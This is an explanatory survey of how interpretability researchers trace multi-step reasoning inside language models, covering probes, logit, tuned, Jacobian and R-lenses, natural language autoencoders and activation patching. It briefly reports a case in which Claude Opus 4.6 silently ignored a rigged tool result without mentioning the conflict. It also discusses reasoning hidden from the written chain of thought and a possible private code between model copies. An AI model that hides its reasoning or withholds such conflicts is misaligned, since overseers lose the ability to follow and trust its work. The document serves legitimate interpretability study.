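# How language models carry out multi-step reasoning: tracing the steps across layers with probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

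## Where a reasoning step can sit inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by repeating this operation, adding one piece each time. Many questions take several steps to answer, with one step using the result of another. A model can write these steps out before its answer, in text that researchers call a chain of thought, or it can carry them out where the user can't see them, in the arithmetic that runs between the prompt and the next piece of text.

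Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies this arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field and distinguishes it from ordinary testing, which records what a model outputs but not how the model computes it. Interpretability methods can display intermediate steps, such as a name that appears halfway through the network or a diagram of parts that influence each other. A display can accurately show what the network contains but misrepresent how the network reached its answer. Most of the difficulty in the field comes from determining when this has happened.

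### One prompt, from input to prediction

*Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which is correctly completed with "Lula". A person would need to look up singer(Superstition) = Stevie Wonder and then mother(Stevie Wonder) = Lula. Each lookup is a hop. Stevie Wonder, whom the prompt doesn't name, is the bridge entity, meaning the result of the first hop that the second hop needs as input.

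A program first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network then replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, the smallest of the three models that Yang and colleagues tested, the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then pass through 32 layers. Llama 2, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. Each transformer layer has two parts: attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

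Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, so that one layer turns a vector h into

h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

The running total at each position is called the residual stream. Apart from some rescaling between the parts, the final vector is the token's starting vector plus every update the layers have added. This helps interpretability researchers because they can split the sum into its terms and examine how much each component contributed.

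Each layer's attention consists of many units, called heads, that run in parallel. A head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. It multiplies the query with each key to get a score, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and adds the weighted average of the values (after one more linear map) to the residual stream. At the position of "is", for example, a head could put most of its weight on "Superstition" and copy over information that earlier layers have gathered there.

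The MLP expands the vector into a larger set of numbers, called neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to the original size. In the original transformer, this function sets negative values to zero. According to Barez and colleagues, much of the evidence on where transformers store facts points to the MLPs. If a vector already combines "singer of" with "Superstition", the MLP might therefore add "Stevie Wonder" to it.

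The unembedding comes after the last layer. The network rescales the vector at "is" and multiplies it by a matrix with one column per vocabulary token, which gives every token a score. A final function converts the scores into probabilities. If the model answers correctly, the first token of "Lula" gets the highest probability. A lens applies the same map to a vector from an earlier layer, such as layer 15. The other common way to read the vectors is with a probe, a small classifier trained on them.

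### Depth and time

One forward pass turns the input tokens into probabilities for the next token. To answer without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to complete both hops in that pass, so some layer must produce "Stevie Wonder" early enough for later layers to look up his mother. With a chain of thought, the model can write "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder. His mother is" and look up her name in later passes, which receive "Stevie Wonder" as input tokens at the first layer.

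A chain of reasoning can run through the layers of a single forward pass (depth) or across the tokens that the model writes (time). *Physics of Language Models* (2026) treats these axes as orthogonal, so they can be combined. If each written step covers two hops instead of one, the same amount of text can, at least in principle, hold twice as many hops. A written argument may therefore report the model's reasoning accurately in every line and still omit steps that took place inside the layers.

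The number of sequential steps is limited because information in a transformer moves only up to higher layers and forward to later positions. Layer 21 can use layer 20's output from earlier positions, but layer 5 cannot. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) argue in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that an ordinary transformer can pass information back to lower layers only by emitting a token. Longer prompts and wider layers let the network do more work in parallel, but a 32-layer model still has only 32 rounds of attention and MLP for a sequence in which each step depends on the previous one.

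*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that, without written steps, a transformer with a constant number of layers and constant numerical precision can solve only problems in the class AC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a depth that stays constant as the input grows. With T written steps, the same kind of transformer can solve anything that a Boolean circuit of T gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps logarithmic in the input length adds little, but a linear number is enough to recognise every regular language, meaning every pattern that a machine with a finite set of states can check. Both results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, and they don't establish whether training would find those weights.

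A closer match to hops is function composition, since mother(singer(x)) is one function applied to the output of another. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) proves, without leaning on any unproved conjecture, that a transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence over an input of n tokens if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where H is the number of heads, d their dimension and p the bits of precision. The exponent is tiny, though. For a single layer it is 1/16, so even with a million tokens the right-hand side is only about 2.4, and every real model is far above that. The theorem establishes that a limit exists and is no help in finding it for a model in use.

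Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to put numbers on real models. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest run of elementary operations that passes through no interpretable intermediate result such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, upper bounds range from 4,490 (1B) to 11,662 (27B) at full context length. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a rule of thumb for a similar measure on standard transformers,

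depth ≈ L · (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17),

with L layers, vectors of d numbers and S tokens of context. The brackets round up. Llama 2 7B, with 4,096 tokens of context, comes to 32 × 77, or about 2,500. Nobody should read that as 2,500 reasoning steps. The unit is an operation on two numbers, and a single factual lookup uses up a great many of them; how many hops fit into a pass is something only experiments can settle. The measure is better suited to comparisons. Sheffield and colleagues find that it has grown slowly in models with public weights, none of which exceeds 17,000 if it reasons in text, and that developers have bought extra serial computation by having models write more.

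Some newer designs loosen the constraint. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times within a pass, and a latent-reasoning model feeds its hidden vector back in place of a token, so in both cases the depth of computation available without writing a token grows with the number of repeats. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI had built looping into part of Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. For looped and latent-reasoning models, depth should be measured by the number of times layers are applied, which can exceed the number of layers.

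A written token also carries little information, at most 15 bits for a vocabulary of 32,000, while the vector that produced it has 4,096 numbers. But the model's internal vectors remain available to later positions through attention at higher layers. The words "Stevie Wonder" in a chain of thought may therefore carry the result forward, or the model may pass it through those vectors without needing the words.

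### Features as directions

If "Stevie Wonder" is present in a vector of 4,096 numbers, in what form? Hardly ever as one number with that meaning. The usual working assumption, which goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of possible vectors. Such a direction is a feature, and a vector is roughly a weighted sum of them:

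h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

Here φ₁ might be the direction for Stevie Wonder and α₁ how strongly it is active. One can read α₁ by multiplying h and φ₁ entry by entry and adding up the results (the dot product), and change it by adding a multiple of φ₁ to h or subtracting one from it.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks represent the extra concepts by letting directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example with three features in a plane, at 120° to each other. Here the features are called singer, mother and song, and their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Any two of these directions have a dot product of about −0.5. A readout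 takes the dot product of a vector with each direction and sets negative results to zero.

| Active, each at strength 1 | Vector | Singer reads | Mother reads | Song reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singer | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| singer and mother | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one feature active, the reading is exact, so two dimensions can hold three features. With two active, each reads at half strength. With all three active, the vector is the same as with none, and no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart. The scheme works only if features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. Arranging five directions in the plane as a regular pentagon introduces a new kind of error. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of 0.31, so an absent feature reads 0.31 when a neighbour is fully active, and a weak reading for a concept can be entirely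 due to interference.

A linear readout can also miss a feature that is present, so a poor linear reading is weak evidence that the feature is missing. Shi and colleagues store two features in a single number, as the difference between them. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, a readout that sets negative values to zero recovers about 99% of the variance of each, while the best purely linear readout recovers at most 50%.

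It is not yet clear how far any of this applies to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed small trained networks arranging their features in triangles and pentagons like these, and called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Barez and colleagues list representations that single directions describe badly, and treat the linear representation hypothesis as an approximation that works in some settings. They say superposition is not yet an established fact about large language models. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts do not prove superposition, although they are often cited as the evidence for it. Two features at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons produce the same mixed responses with no overlap.

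### Four standards for a claimed step

Suppose a researcher concludes that at layer 12, on the last token of "Superstition", the model has computed "Stevie Wonder". Shi and colleagues grade such claims on six levels, and Barez and colleagues grade them on five dimensions. For reasoning steps, four standards matter most.

Presence is the weakest claim. It means that the vector at that place contains information about Stevie Wonder, so some decoder can detect him better with the vector than without it.

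Effect is a stricter test, met only if changing the step changes the answer as expected. If a researcher replaces the Stevie Wonder direction with the one for Michael Jackson, the model should name Jackson's mother, Katherine, instead of Wonder's mother, Lula. It isn't enough for the model to stop answering "Lula", since almost any kind of damage could cause that.

A model can represent an intermediate step without using it to produce the answer. Suppose a model's last vector has two numbers. The first is 1 when the prompt describes Stevie Wonder and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 when the prompt contains the exact phrase "mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", which appeared next to the name Lula in the training data, and 0 otherwise. The unembedding computes the score for "Lula" as 0 times the first number plus 5 times the second. On the example prompt, the vector is (1, 1) and the score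 is 5. A probe on the first number detects the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, without error, but setting that number to 0 leaves the score at 5 because the score depends only on the memorised phrase.

A reasoning step must come before the computation that uses it. The bridge entity therefore has to appear at a lower layer than the lookup that depends on it, and at the same position or an earlier one. If "Lula" is already settled at layer 15 and "Stevie Wonder" first appears at layer 20, then "Stevie Wonder" cannot have been an input to the answer in that pass. Likewise, a written step cannot have contributed to the answer if the model had in effect fixed that answer before writing the step.

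Coverage requires that the identified steps leave little of the computation unexplained. Barez and colleagues describe a test that keeps only the components in the explanation, replaces the activity of everything else with reference values, and divides the resulting performance by that of the intact model. If the probability of "Lula" is 0.60 in the intact model and 0.45 in the reduced one, the ratio is 0.75, and a quarter of the performance depends on something the explanation leaves out. Coverage matters even for a step that does well on presence, effect and order, because a model may reach one answer by several routes at once. Yang and colleagues expect these routes to range from matching words that often occur together to a genuine two-hop lookup, and the lookup may not be the route that largely determines the output.

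## Reading intermediate results layer by layer

A readout converts the vector at one layer and position into something a person can interpret, such as a number, a ranked list of words, or a sentence. Repeating it at every layer gives a timeline. For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", a model that worked one operation at a time would compute 21, then 42, then 49, so a researcher would look for those numbers in that order across the layers. Several methods can produce such a timeline, but the results of each can be misleading.

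### Probes

To train a linear probe for the first of those numbers, a researcher runs the model on thousands of problems of the form (p + q) * r + s, saves the vector h at the equals sign in, say, layer 12, and labels each vector with the correct value of p + q. The probe is then fitted to predict the label:

ŷ = g(Wh + b).

Training adjusts only W and b, while the language model's weights stay fixed. The function g returns its input unchanged when the probe predicts a number, and is the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, when the probe predicts a category. The researcher measures accuracy on problems held back from training and repeats the process at every layer.

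Hou and colleagues applied the idea to whole chains of reasoning in *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023). Their MechanisticProbe is meant to recover a reasoning tree, a diagram of which items combine to give which result. In the arithmetic example, 4 and 17 would join at 21, 21 and 2 at 42, and 42 and 7 at 49. The probe's input is the model's attention weights, not its residual stream, and a 100-token input to LLaMA produces millions of them. Hou and colleagues kept the probe simple because a powerful one might learn to solve the task itself. Attention weights are limited as evidence because they show where information could have moved from, but not what it was. Barez and colleagues also cite work in which attention weights correlated only weakly with causal importance.

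How would anyone know that a probe had learned the task? Hewitt and Liang's answer, which Barez and colleagues recommend as standard practice, is a control task. The researcher gives the inputs random labels, trains the same kind of probe on them, and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones, while a simpler probe scores 88% and 50%. The first is more accurate on the real labels, but its selectivity is only 5 points because it can fit almost any labels. The second has a selectivity of 38 points, which is much better evidence that the vectors contain the property.

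This check can miss a probe that does the arithmetic itself. Suppose layer 12 stores 4 along one direction and 17 along another, and the model has not yet added them. A linear probe can give both directions a weight of 1 and return 21. Its selectivity would be high because it would fail on random labels, even though the probe did the addition. The product is a safer target because no weighted sum of separate codes for p, q and r equals (p + q) × r for all values. A nonlinear probe, however, could compute the product too. Barez and colleagues describe a result by Sutter and colleagues in which a sufficiently complex mapping could match even a randomly initialised network to an algorithm of the researcher's choice. They advise using the least expressive probe that works and comparing it with probes trained on random representations.

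None of these controls tests whether the model uses the information the probe finds. That information may be a byproduct that no later layer uses. Barez and colleagues therefore treat probing as a way to generate hypotheses, which then have to be tested with interventions.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

A probe can find only what somebody thought to label. A lens needs no labels, because it borrows the model's own vocabulary. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, skips all the remaining layers and sends the current vector h straight to the unembedding matrix W_U:

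logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h)),

where norm is the model's final rescaling step. This can work because anything in the residual stream that later layers leave alone reaches the unembedding unchanged. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B, where the lens might find C among the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and in first place at the end.

When the logit lens fails, the usual cause is that layers represent the same information in different formats. For example, a model's vectors might have two numbers each, with the unembedding reading the first as the score for "Wonder" and the second as the score for "blue". If layer 10 represents Stevie Wonder as (0, 1) and later layers move the second number into the first slot, the logit lens at layer 10 returns "blue". The vector already represents Stevie Wonder, but the lens decodes it with the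 unembedding, which only fits the format used at the end of the network.

The tuned lens, from Belrose and colleagues, learns a correction for each layer:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ)).

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ to minimize the average difference between the readout and the model's final output over a large body of text. The difference is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over tokens of p_final × log(p_final / p_lens). In the two-number model, the trained lens would move the second number into the first slot.

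The final output is the wrong training target, however, for a lens meant to trace reasoning. Suppose the model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" with "Lula" at 90% and "Stevie" at 10%, ignoring other tokens, and that the vector at layer 15 contains the singer but not yet his mother. A readout with "Stevie" at 90% and "Lula" at 10% would describe that layer well, but its divergence from the final output would be about 1.76, while a readout that already had "Lula" at 90% would have a divergence of zero. Minimizing this divergence therefore trains the lens to predict the answer from whatever correlates with it and to leave out the intermediate step, as far as a single linear map per layer allows. Barez and colleagues report evidence that the tuned lens does skip intermediate computation more than the cruder logit lens. An answer that appears early under a tuned lens is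 thus poor evidence that the model had computed it by that layer.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in July 2026. It also has one matrix per layer, but the matrix comes from measuring the model's sensitivity to small changes, and no one trains it to predict the output. Nudge one number in the vector at layer ℓ and position t, and the final-layer vectors shift at that position and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these shifts: its entry in row i and column j gives the change in the i-th final number per unit of change in the j-th number at layer ℓ. The lens matrix is the average of these tables,

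J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

taken over source positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over prompts, of which the original work used about 1,000 according to *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*. In practice, backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, supplies the tables. For a model with 4,096 numbers per vector, each layer ends up with one matrix of about 16.8 million entries. The readout is

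J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)).

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-number model, J_ℓ has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), so it turns (0, 1) into (1, 0), and the readout is "Wonder".

"Stevie" is a bad guess for the next word after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", so a lens that looks only at the next token is unlikely to display it. But in ordinary text, a vector that represents Stevie Wonder tends to make his name more likely somewhere in the following sentences, and averaging over later positions captures that effect. Averaging over prompts removes effects that the vector has only in one particular context. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the top tokens as those an activation tends to produce across contexts.

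The J-lens is built from derivatives, so it gives better evidence of causation than the tuned lens, which relies on correlation. But because the J-lens is averaged, it describes a typical effect, and a direction that usually promotes "Stevie" may do nothing on a particular prompt. Researchers can test this by using the same directions to swap or remove a concept and observing the effect.

Those directions have a simple form. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the lens as a set of dot products. If u_w is the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, and Γ is the fixed gain that the final normalisation applies to each number, then

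d_ℓ(w) = J_ℓᵀ Γᵀ u_w

is the lens vector for w, and the dot product of d_ℓ(w) with h determines the token's place in the ranking. The normalisation also divides every score by a common factor, which leaves the order unchanged. One matrix therefore yields a labelled direction for every token in the vocabulary, at no further cost.

The J-space consists of the vectors that a few of these directions can build:

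h ≈ a₁d_ℓ(w₁) + a₂d_ℓ(w₂) + … + a_k d_ℓ(w_k), with every a ≥ 0 and k small.

Both restrictions are needed. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives 32,000 lens vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so without limits on the number of terms or the sign of their weights, there would normally be infinitely many ways to write any h as a combination of them, and the list of tokens would mean nothing. Requiring few terms makes the description informative. Requiring positive weights means that a concept can be present or absent, but not negative. For the layer-15 vector above, the decomposition might consist of "Stevie" and "mother" plus a remainder that the lens cannot express as tokens. It can also be less repetitive than the ranked list, in which "Stevie", "Wonder" and "singer" may all score highly because of the same underlying content.

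The readouts are most informative in the middle of the network. Barez and colleagues put the useful range at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which would correspond to about layers 12 to 29 in a 32-layer model. In earlier layers, the top tokens are noisy and hard to interpret. In later layers, they converge on the token the model is about to output, so a top token of "49" in the last few layers shows the model's prediction but little about how the model reached it.

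Within the band, the lens can identify only concepts that have their own tokens. Barez and colleagues use the word "photoperiodism", which a tokenizer may split into fragments. If "photo" tops the list, the vector might represent photoperiodism, photography or a photo. The same problem can affect arithmetic. A researcher can follow 21, 42 and 49 directly if the vocabulary has a token for each two-digit number, but if it splits numbers into digits, a "2" could belong to 21, 42 or the multiplier in the prompt.

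How well the J-lens works may also depend on the model. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* tested it on OpenAI's small 2019 model and found that it did worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers compared. With a lens built from 150 sequences, the correct answer ranked 11,184th at the first layer and reached single digits only at the last, where the logit lens was nearly perfect. That is still far fewer sequences than the original lens used, but increasing the number from 30 in the first attempt made essentially no difference, which is evidence against the small sample being the cause. Part of the test scored the lenses on finding the correct answer instead of an intermediate result. The J-lens isn't designed for that, but the post reports that it also did worse on the task that should have favoured it.

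### Why the early layers are noisy, and attempts to fix them

The lens's output may be noisy in the early layers because those layers contain nothing that corresponds to a word, or because they contain something that does and the lens can't decode it. The difference matters for working out which layer completes a reasoning step. If "Stevie Wonder" first shows up at layer 12, the first hop may have finished there, or it may have finished at layer 5 in a form the lens can't decode.

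Yan and colleagues analyse where the lens should go wrong. They treat everything above layer ℓ as one function f, which maps the current vector to the average of the final vectors that follow. The best linear stand-in for f, in the sense of least squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹.

The J-lens uses the average slope of f instead. This equals the least-squares slope when h follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution, a result proved by the statistician Charles Stein, but the two can differ for other distributions. For example, the function f(h) = h³ has slope 3h². If h is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. If h instead clusters tightly around −1 and +1, the average slope is still about 3, but a line through the two clusters has a slope of 1, so the average slope overstates the true relationship threefold.

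That is one source of error, and curvature is another, since no straight line reproduces h³. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, Yan and colleagues found that both errors shrink as the source layer approaches the output. This supports the view that early readouts fail at least partly because the linear approximation is poor in early layers, but it doesn't show how much readable content those layers have.

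Some pairs of positions also contribute much more to the average than others. Yan and colleagues computed each pair's "energy", the squared size of the Jacobian from one position to the other, and found that a small fraction of pairs accounts for most of the total. Many high-energy pairs link a position to itself or a close neighbour, which corresponds to preparing the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or collect input from many earlier ones. The remaining pairs contribute little signal, so the researchers rebuilt the lens from the high-energy pairs alone. They scored the lens by counting the combinations of layer and position at which a known intermediate concept ranks in the top ten, so a higher score is better.

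| Position pairs used | Two-hop questions | Order of operations | Multilingual | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 16.58 | 12.82 | 40.07 | 18.71 |
| Top 50% | 15.58 | 12.56 | 38.53 | 18.60 |
| Top 20% | 16.35 | 17.36 | 48.40 | 22.14 |
| Top 10% | 15.78 | 18.26 | 47.38 | 22.00 |
| Top 1% | 13.26 | 11.82 | 31.56 | 16.45 |

Keeping only the top 10% or 20% of pairs by energy helps on average, and helps a lot on the order of operations. It doesn't help on two-hop questions, where the unfiltered lens scores higher than every row below it in the table. Noise from low-energy pairs therefore doesn't seem to be what limits the detection of bridge entities in this model. The score also rises when a concept appears in more places, whether or not the model uses it there.

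*R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* changes how the derivatives are computed. Errors can build up as gradients pass backwards through every layer above the readout. The R-lens keeps the model's forward computation unchanged but replaces some of the local derivatives with simpler coefficients, following a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. For example, many models use the SiLU function inside their MLPs, which multiplies its input z by sigmoid(z), a number between 0 and 1. At z = −2, the output is about −0.24. The ordinary derivative there is −0.09, and multiplying it by −2 gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. The R-lens instead uses sigmoid(−2) = 0.12, which gives the actual output when multiplied by −2. It also treats the scale factor in each normalisation step as a constant, and where an MLP multiplies two branches together, it splits the credit evenly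 between them.

The R-lens and J-lens readouts differ most in the early layers. On the word "sushi" in "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens shows "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens only at layer 14. On "Jordan" in a question about the athlete Michael Jordan's sport, the R-lens shows "basketball" at layer 4 and the J-lens at layer 20. For the misspelling "aganst", the R-lens ranks "against" first at layer 4, and the J-lens never shows it at that position. The R-lens had no advantage in the two smallest models tested, one of each architecture, but its advantage grew with model size. On 30 two-hop questions, removing the R-lens direction for the intermediate result also reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens direction in nearly every model.

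These results are good evidence that early layers have readable content, but weaker evidence about when a hop takes place. A model may retrieve "Japan" whenever "sushi" appears in the input, even in a restaurant review, and only later select it as the answer to "the country where sushi originated". Applying the same readout to sentences that mention sushi but ask nothing about it would help distinguish this routine association from a step in answering the question.

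The R-lens post also compared the lenses with linear probes. For sets of ten concepts, such as ten famous athletes, it found the first layer at which a probe could tell the concepts apart with at least 99% accuracy. The R-lens came much closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it succeeded even earlier than the probe, so the probe is only a rough benchmark. A fair comparison between the lenses also needs identical data. The public collection *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides matched pairs fitted on the same 25 prompts with the same forward pass, so only the gradients differ.

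Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) combined several of these ideas in their J++ lens. It groups the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and merges the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. It uses the R-lens rules for the gradients and filters out spurious tokens at the end. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the J-lens without other changes. They report that it reveals intermediate variables more reliably than either the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present this as an early result.

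### From lists of words to sentences

Even a perfect list of tokens doesn't show how they relate. "Stevie", "mother" and "Lula" could mean that Lula is Stevie's mother, or that the model has identified the singer but not yet selected a name. Some methods therefore use a language model to describe the vector in prose. Patchscopes inserts the vector into a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and lets the model continue the pattern. The model wasn't trained with vectors inserted this way, so the description can degrade. LatentQA trains a model on questions about vectors whose answers are known. But Barez and colleagues cite studies in which such models often reconstructed the original prompt from the vector and used that prompt to work out an answer.

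Like the adding probe, a describing model can perform a reasoning step itself, and it is more powerful than that probe. If a vector contains only "the singer of 'Superstition'", the describing model can supply "Stevie Wonder" from its own knowledge. The description would be true, but the model under study might not have taken the step.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced in May 2026, need no labelled answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the reason for the design: no one knows what an activation really encodes, so no one can check a description of it directly. Instead, one copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns the vector h into a text z. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector.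 Training minimises the average of

‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The verbalizer and the reconstructor first train on Claude's summaries of text, because the verbalizer otherwise produces nonsense. This stage alone brings the share of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, where 0 means always guessing the average vector and 1 means perfect reconstruction. The reconstructor then learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the rebuilt vector is to the original. Full training raises the share of variance explained to between 0.6 and 0.8.

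Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two copies could in principle develop a private code that carries information in word order or punctuation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. Reconstruction quality dropped only slightly, so most of the information appears to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

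During training, the descriptions for three Claude models improved on five tests with known answers, though some gains were small. On a classification test, the descriptions for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the original input would probably do well on all five tests, so they are better for tracking progress than for proving that the descriptions reveal hidden computation. The descriptions mostly agreed with features from sparse autoencoders, an independent way of decomposing the same vectors.

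Editing a description is a more direct check. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the description at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as the rhyme and most often ended on "mouse" or "house", but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the completions were odd.

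In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before the tool replied and then relied on its own result. A separate analysis of the model's features supported this interpretation, finding activity for "ends with 91" while the model was still reading the problem.

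Individual claims in these descriptions remain unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims about the input text and found that a substantial share were false, and that this share stayed about the same throughout training. One description of a passage on Korean historical records named a specific chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. Nobody has a comparable error rate for claims about what the model was computing, such as a name it had looked up but not yet written, because there is no text to check them against.

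---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I did not use S4, the Jacobian lens paper. According to the researcher's note, the tool refused its arXiv copy as "not to be used". The researcher asks you to confirm that it may be cited, and I found no confirmation, so I based the J-lens account on the other pages. Two things you asked for are missing: the paper's result on "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7" (the expression appears only as an illustration) and the share of variance the J-space explains. I can add both if you confirm.

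## Testing whether an intermediate result is used

A readout can show that a vector contains "Stevie Wonder", but testing whether the model uses that intermediate result to reach its answer requires an intervention. The researcher changes the vector partway through a run, lets the remaining layers compute as usual, and compares the new output with the original. If the model now gives the answer implied by the new intermediate result, it was probably using the original result before. This isn't certain, because an intervention can also change the answer in ways unrelated to how the model normally reaches it.

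### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching takes three runs. The researcher first runs the model on a base prompt, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The second run uses a source prompt, here the same sentence with "Billie Jean", a Michael Jackson song, and the researcher saves the vector at one place, such as layer 12 on the last token of the title. The third run repeats the base prompt, but at layer 12 the saved vector replaces the model's own, and the higher layers continue from there. A common measure is the gap between two scores,

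z = score(Katherine) − score(Lula).

Suppose z is −4 on the base prompt and +6 on the source prompt, so changing the whole prompt raises it by 10. If z is +1 in the patched run, the patch has raised it by 5, which is half the total effect.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that copying every position of a layer between aligned prompts always produces the total effect, because the layers above then receive exactly what they would have received on the source prompt. A patch therefore has to copy less than the whole layer to locate anything.

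Even when a small patch flips the answer, we don't know what the copied vector contained. It might have been "Michael Jackson", from which later layers looked up his mother, or it might already have been "Katherine". *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) separates these cases by choosing inputs for which each explanation predicts a different answer. The first input puts Jeff in the room, holding the football, and Bill in the hospital. In the second input, Bill is the one holding it, and he is in the kitchen. The researchers ask about the football in the first input but copy in an internal message from the second. If the network ignores the message, it answers "room". If the message contains a finished answer, the network answers "kitchen". If the message contains only the holder's name, and the receiving module looks up Bill in its own records of the first input, the network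 answers "hospital", which is wrong for both inputs.

He and Wu applied this method to small networks made of separate modules. Two of their models differed only in training data and gave the same results on accuracy, ablation and an ordinary patch, yet one model passed on finished answers while the other did the lookup. In their main 6.9-million-parameter design, the copied message produced the third answer in 97% of cases, compared with 0.4% without it.

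Ablation removes information instead of copying it in. For a direction v of length 1, the researcher subtracts the part of the vector h that lies along v, leaving h − (h·v)v. For a whole neuron or attention head, researchers usually set the output to zero, to its average, or to its value on another prompt. Steering adds a direction, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. Steering results are easy to over-interpret, because a model pushed hard enough towards "Michael Jackson" may name him even if it never used a representation of a singer to reach its original answer.

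### Exchanging one concept for another

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, combine removal and addition in a coordinate swap. They put the J-lens vectors for two tokens, such as v₁ for "spider" and v₂ for "ant", side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V†h, and then h_patched = h + V(s(c) − c).

V† is the pseudoinverse of V. Applying it to h gives the amounts of v₁ and v₂ that together come closest to h, and s swaps those two amounts.

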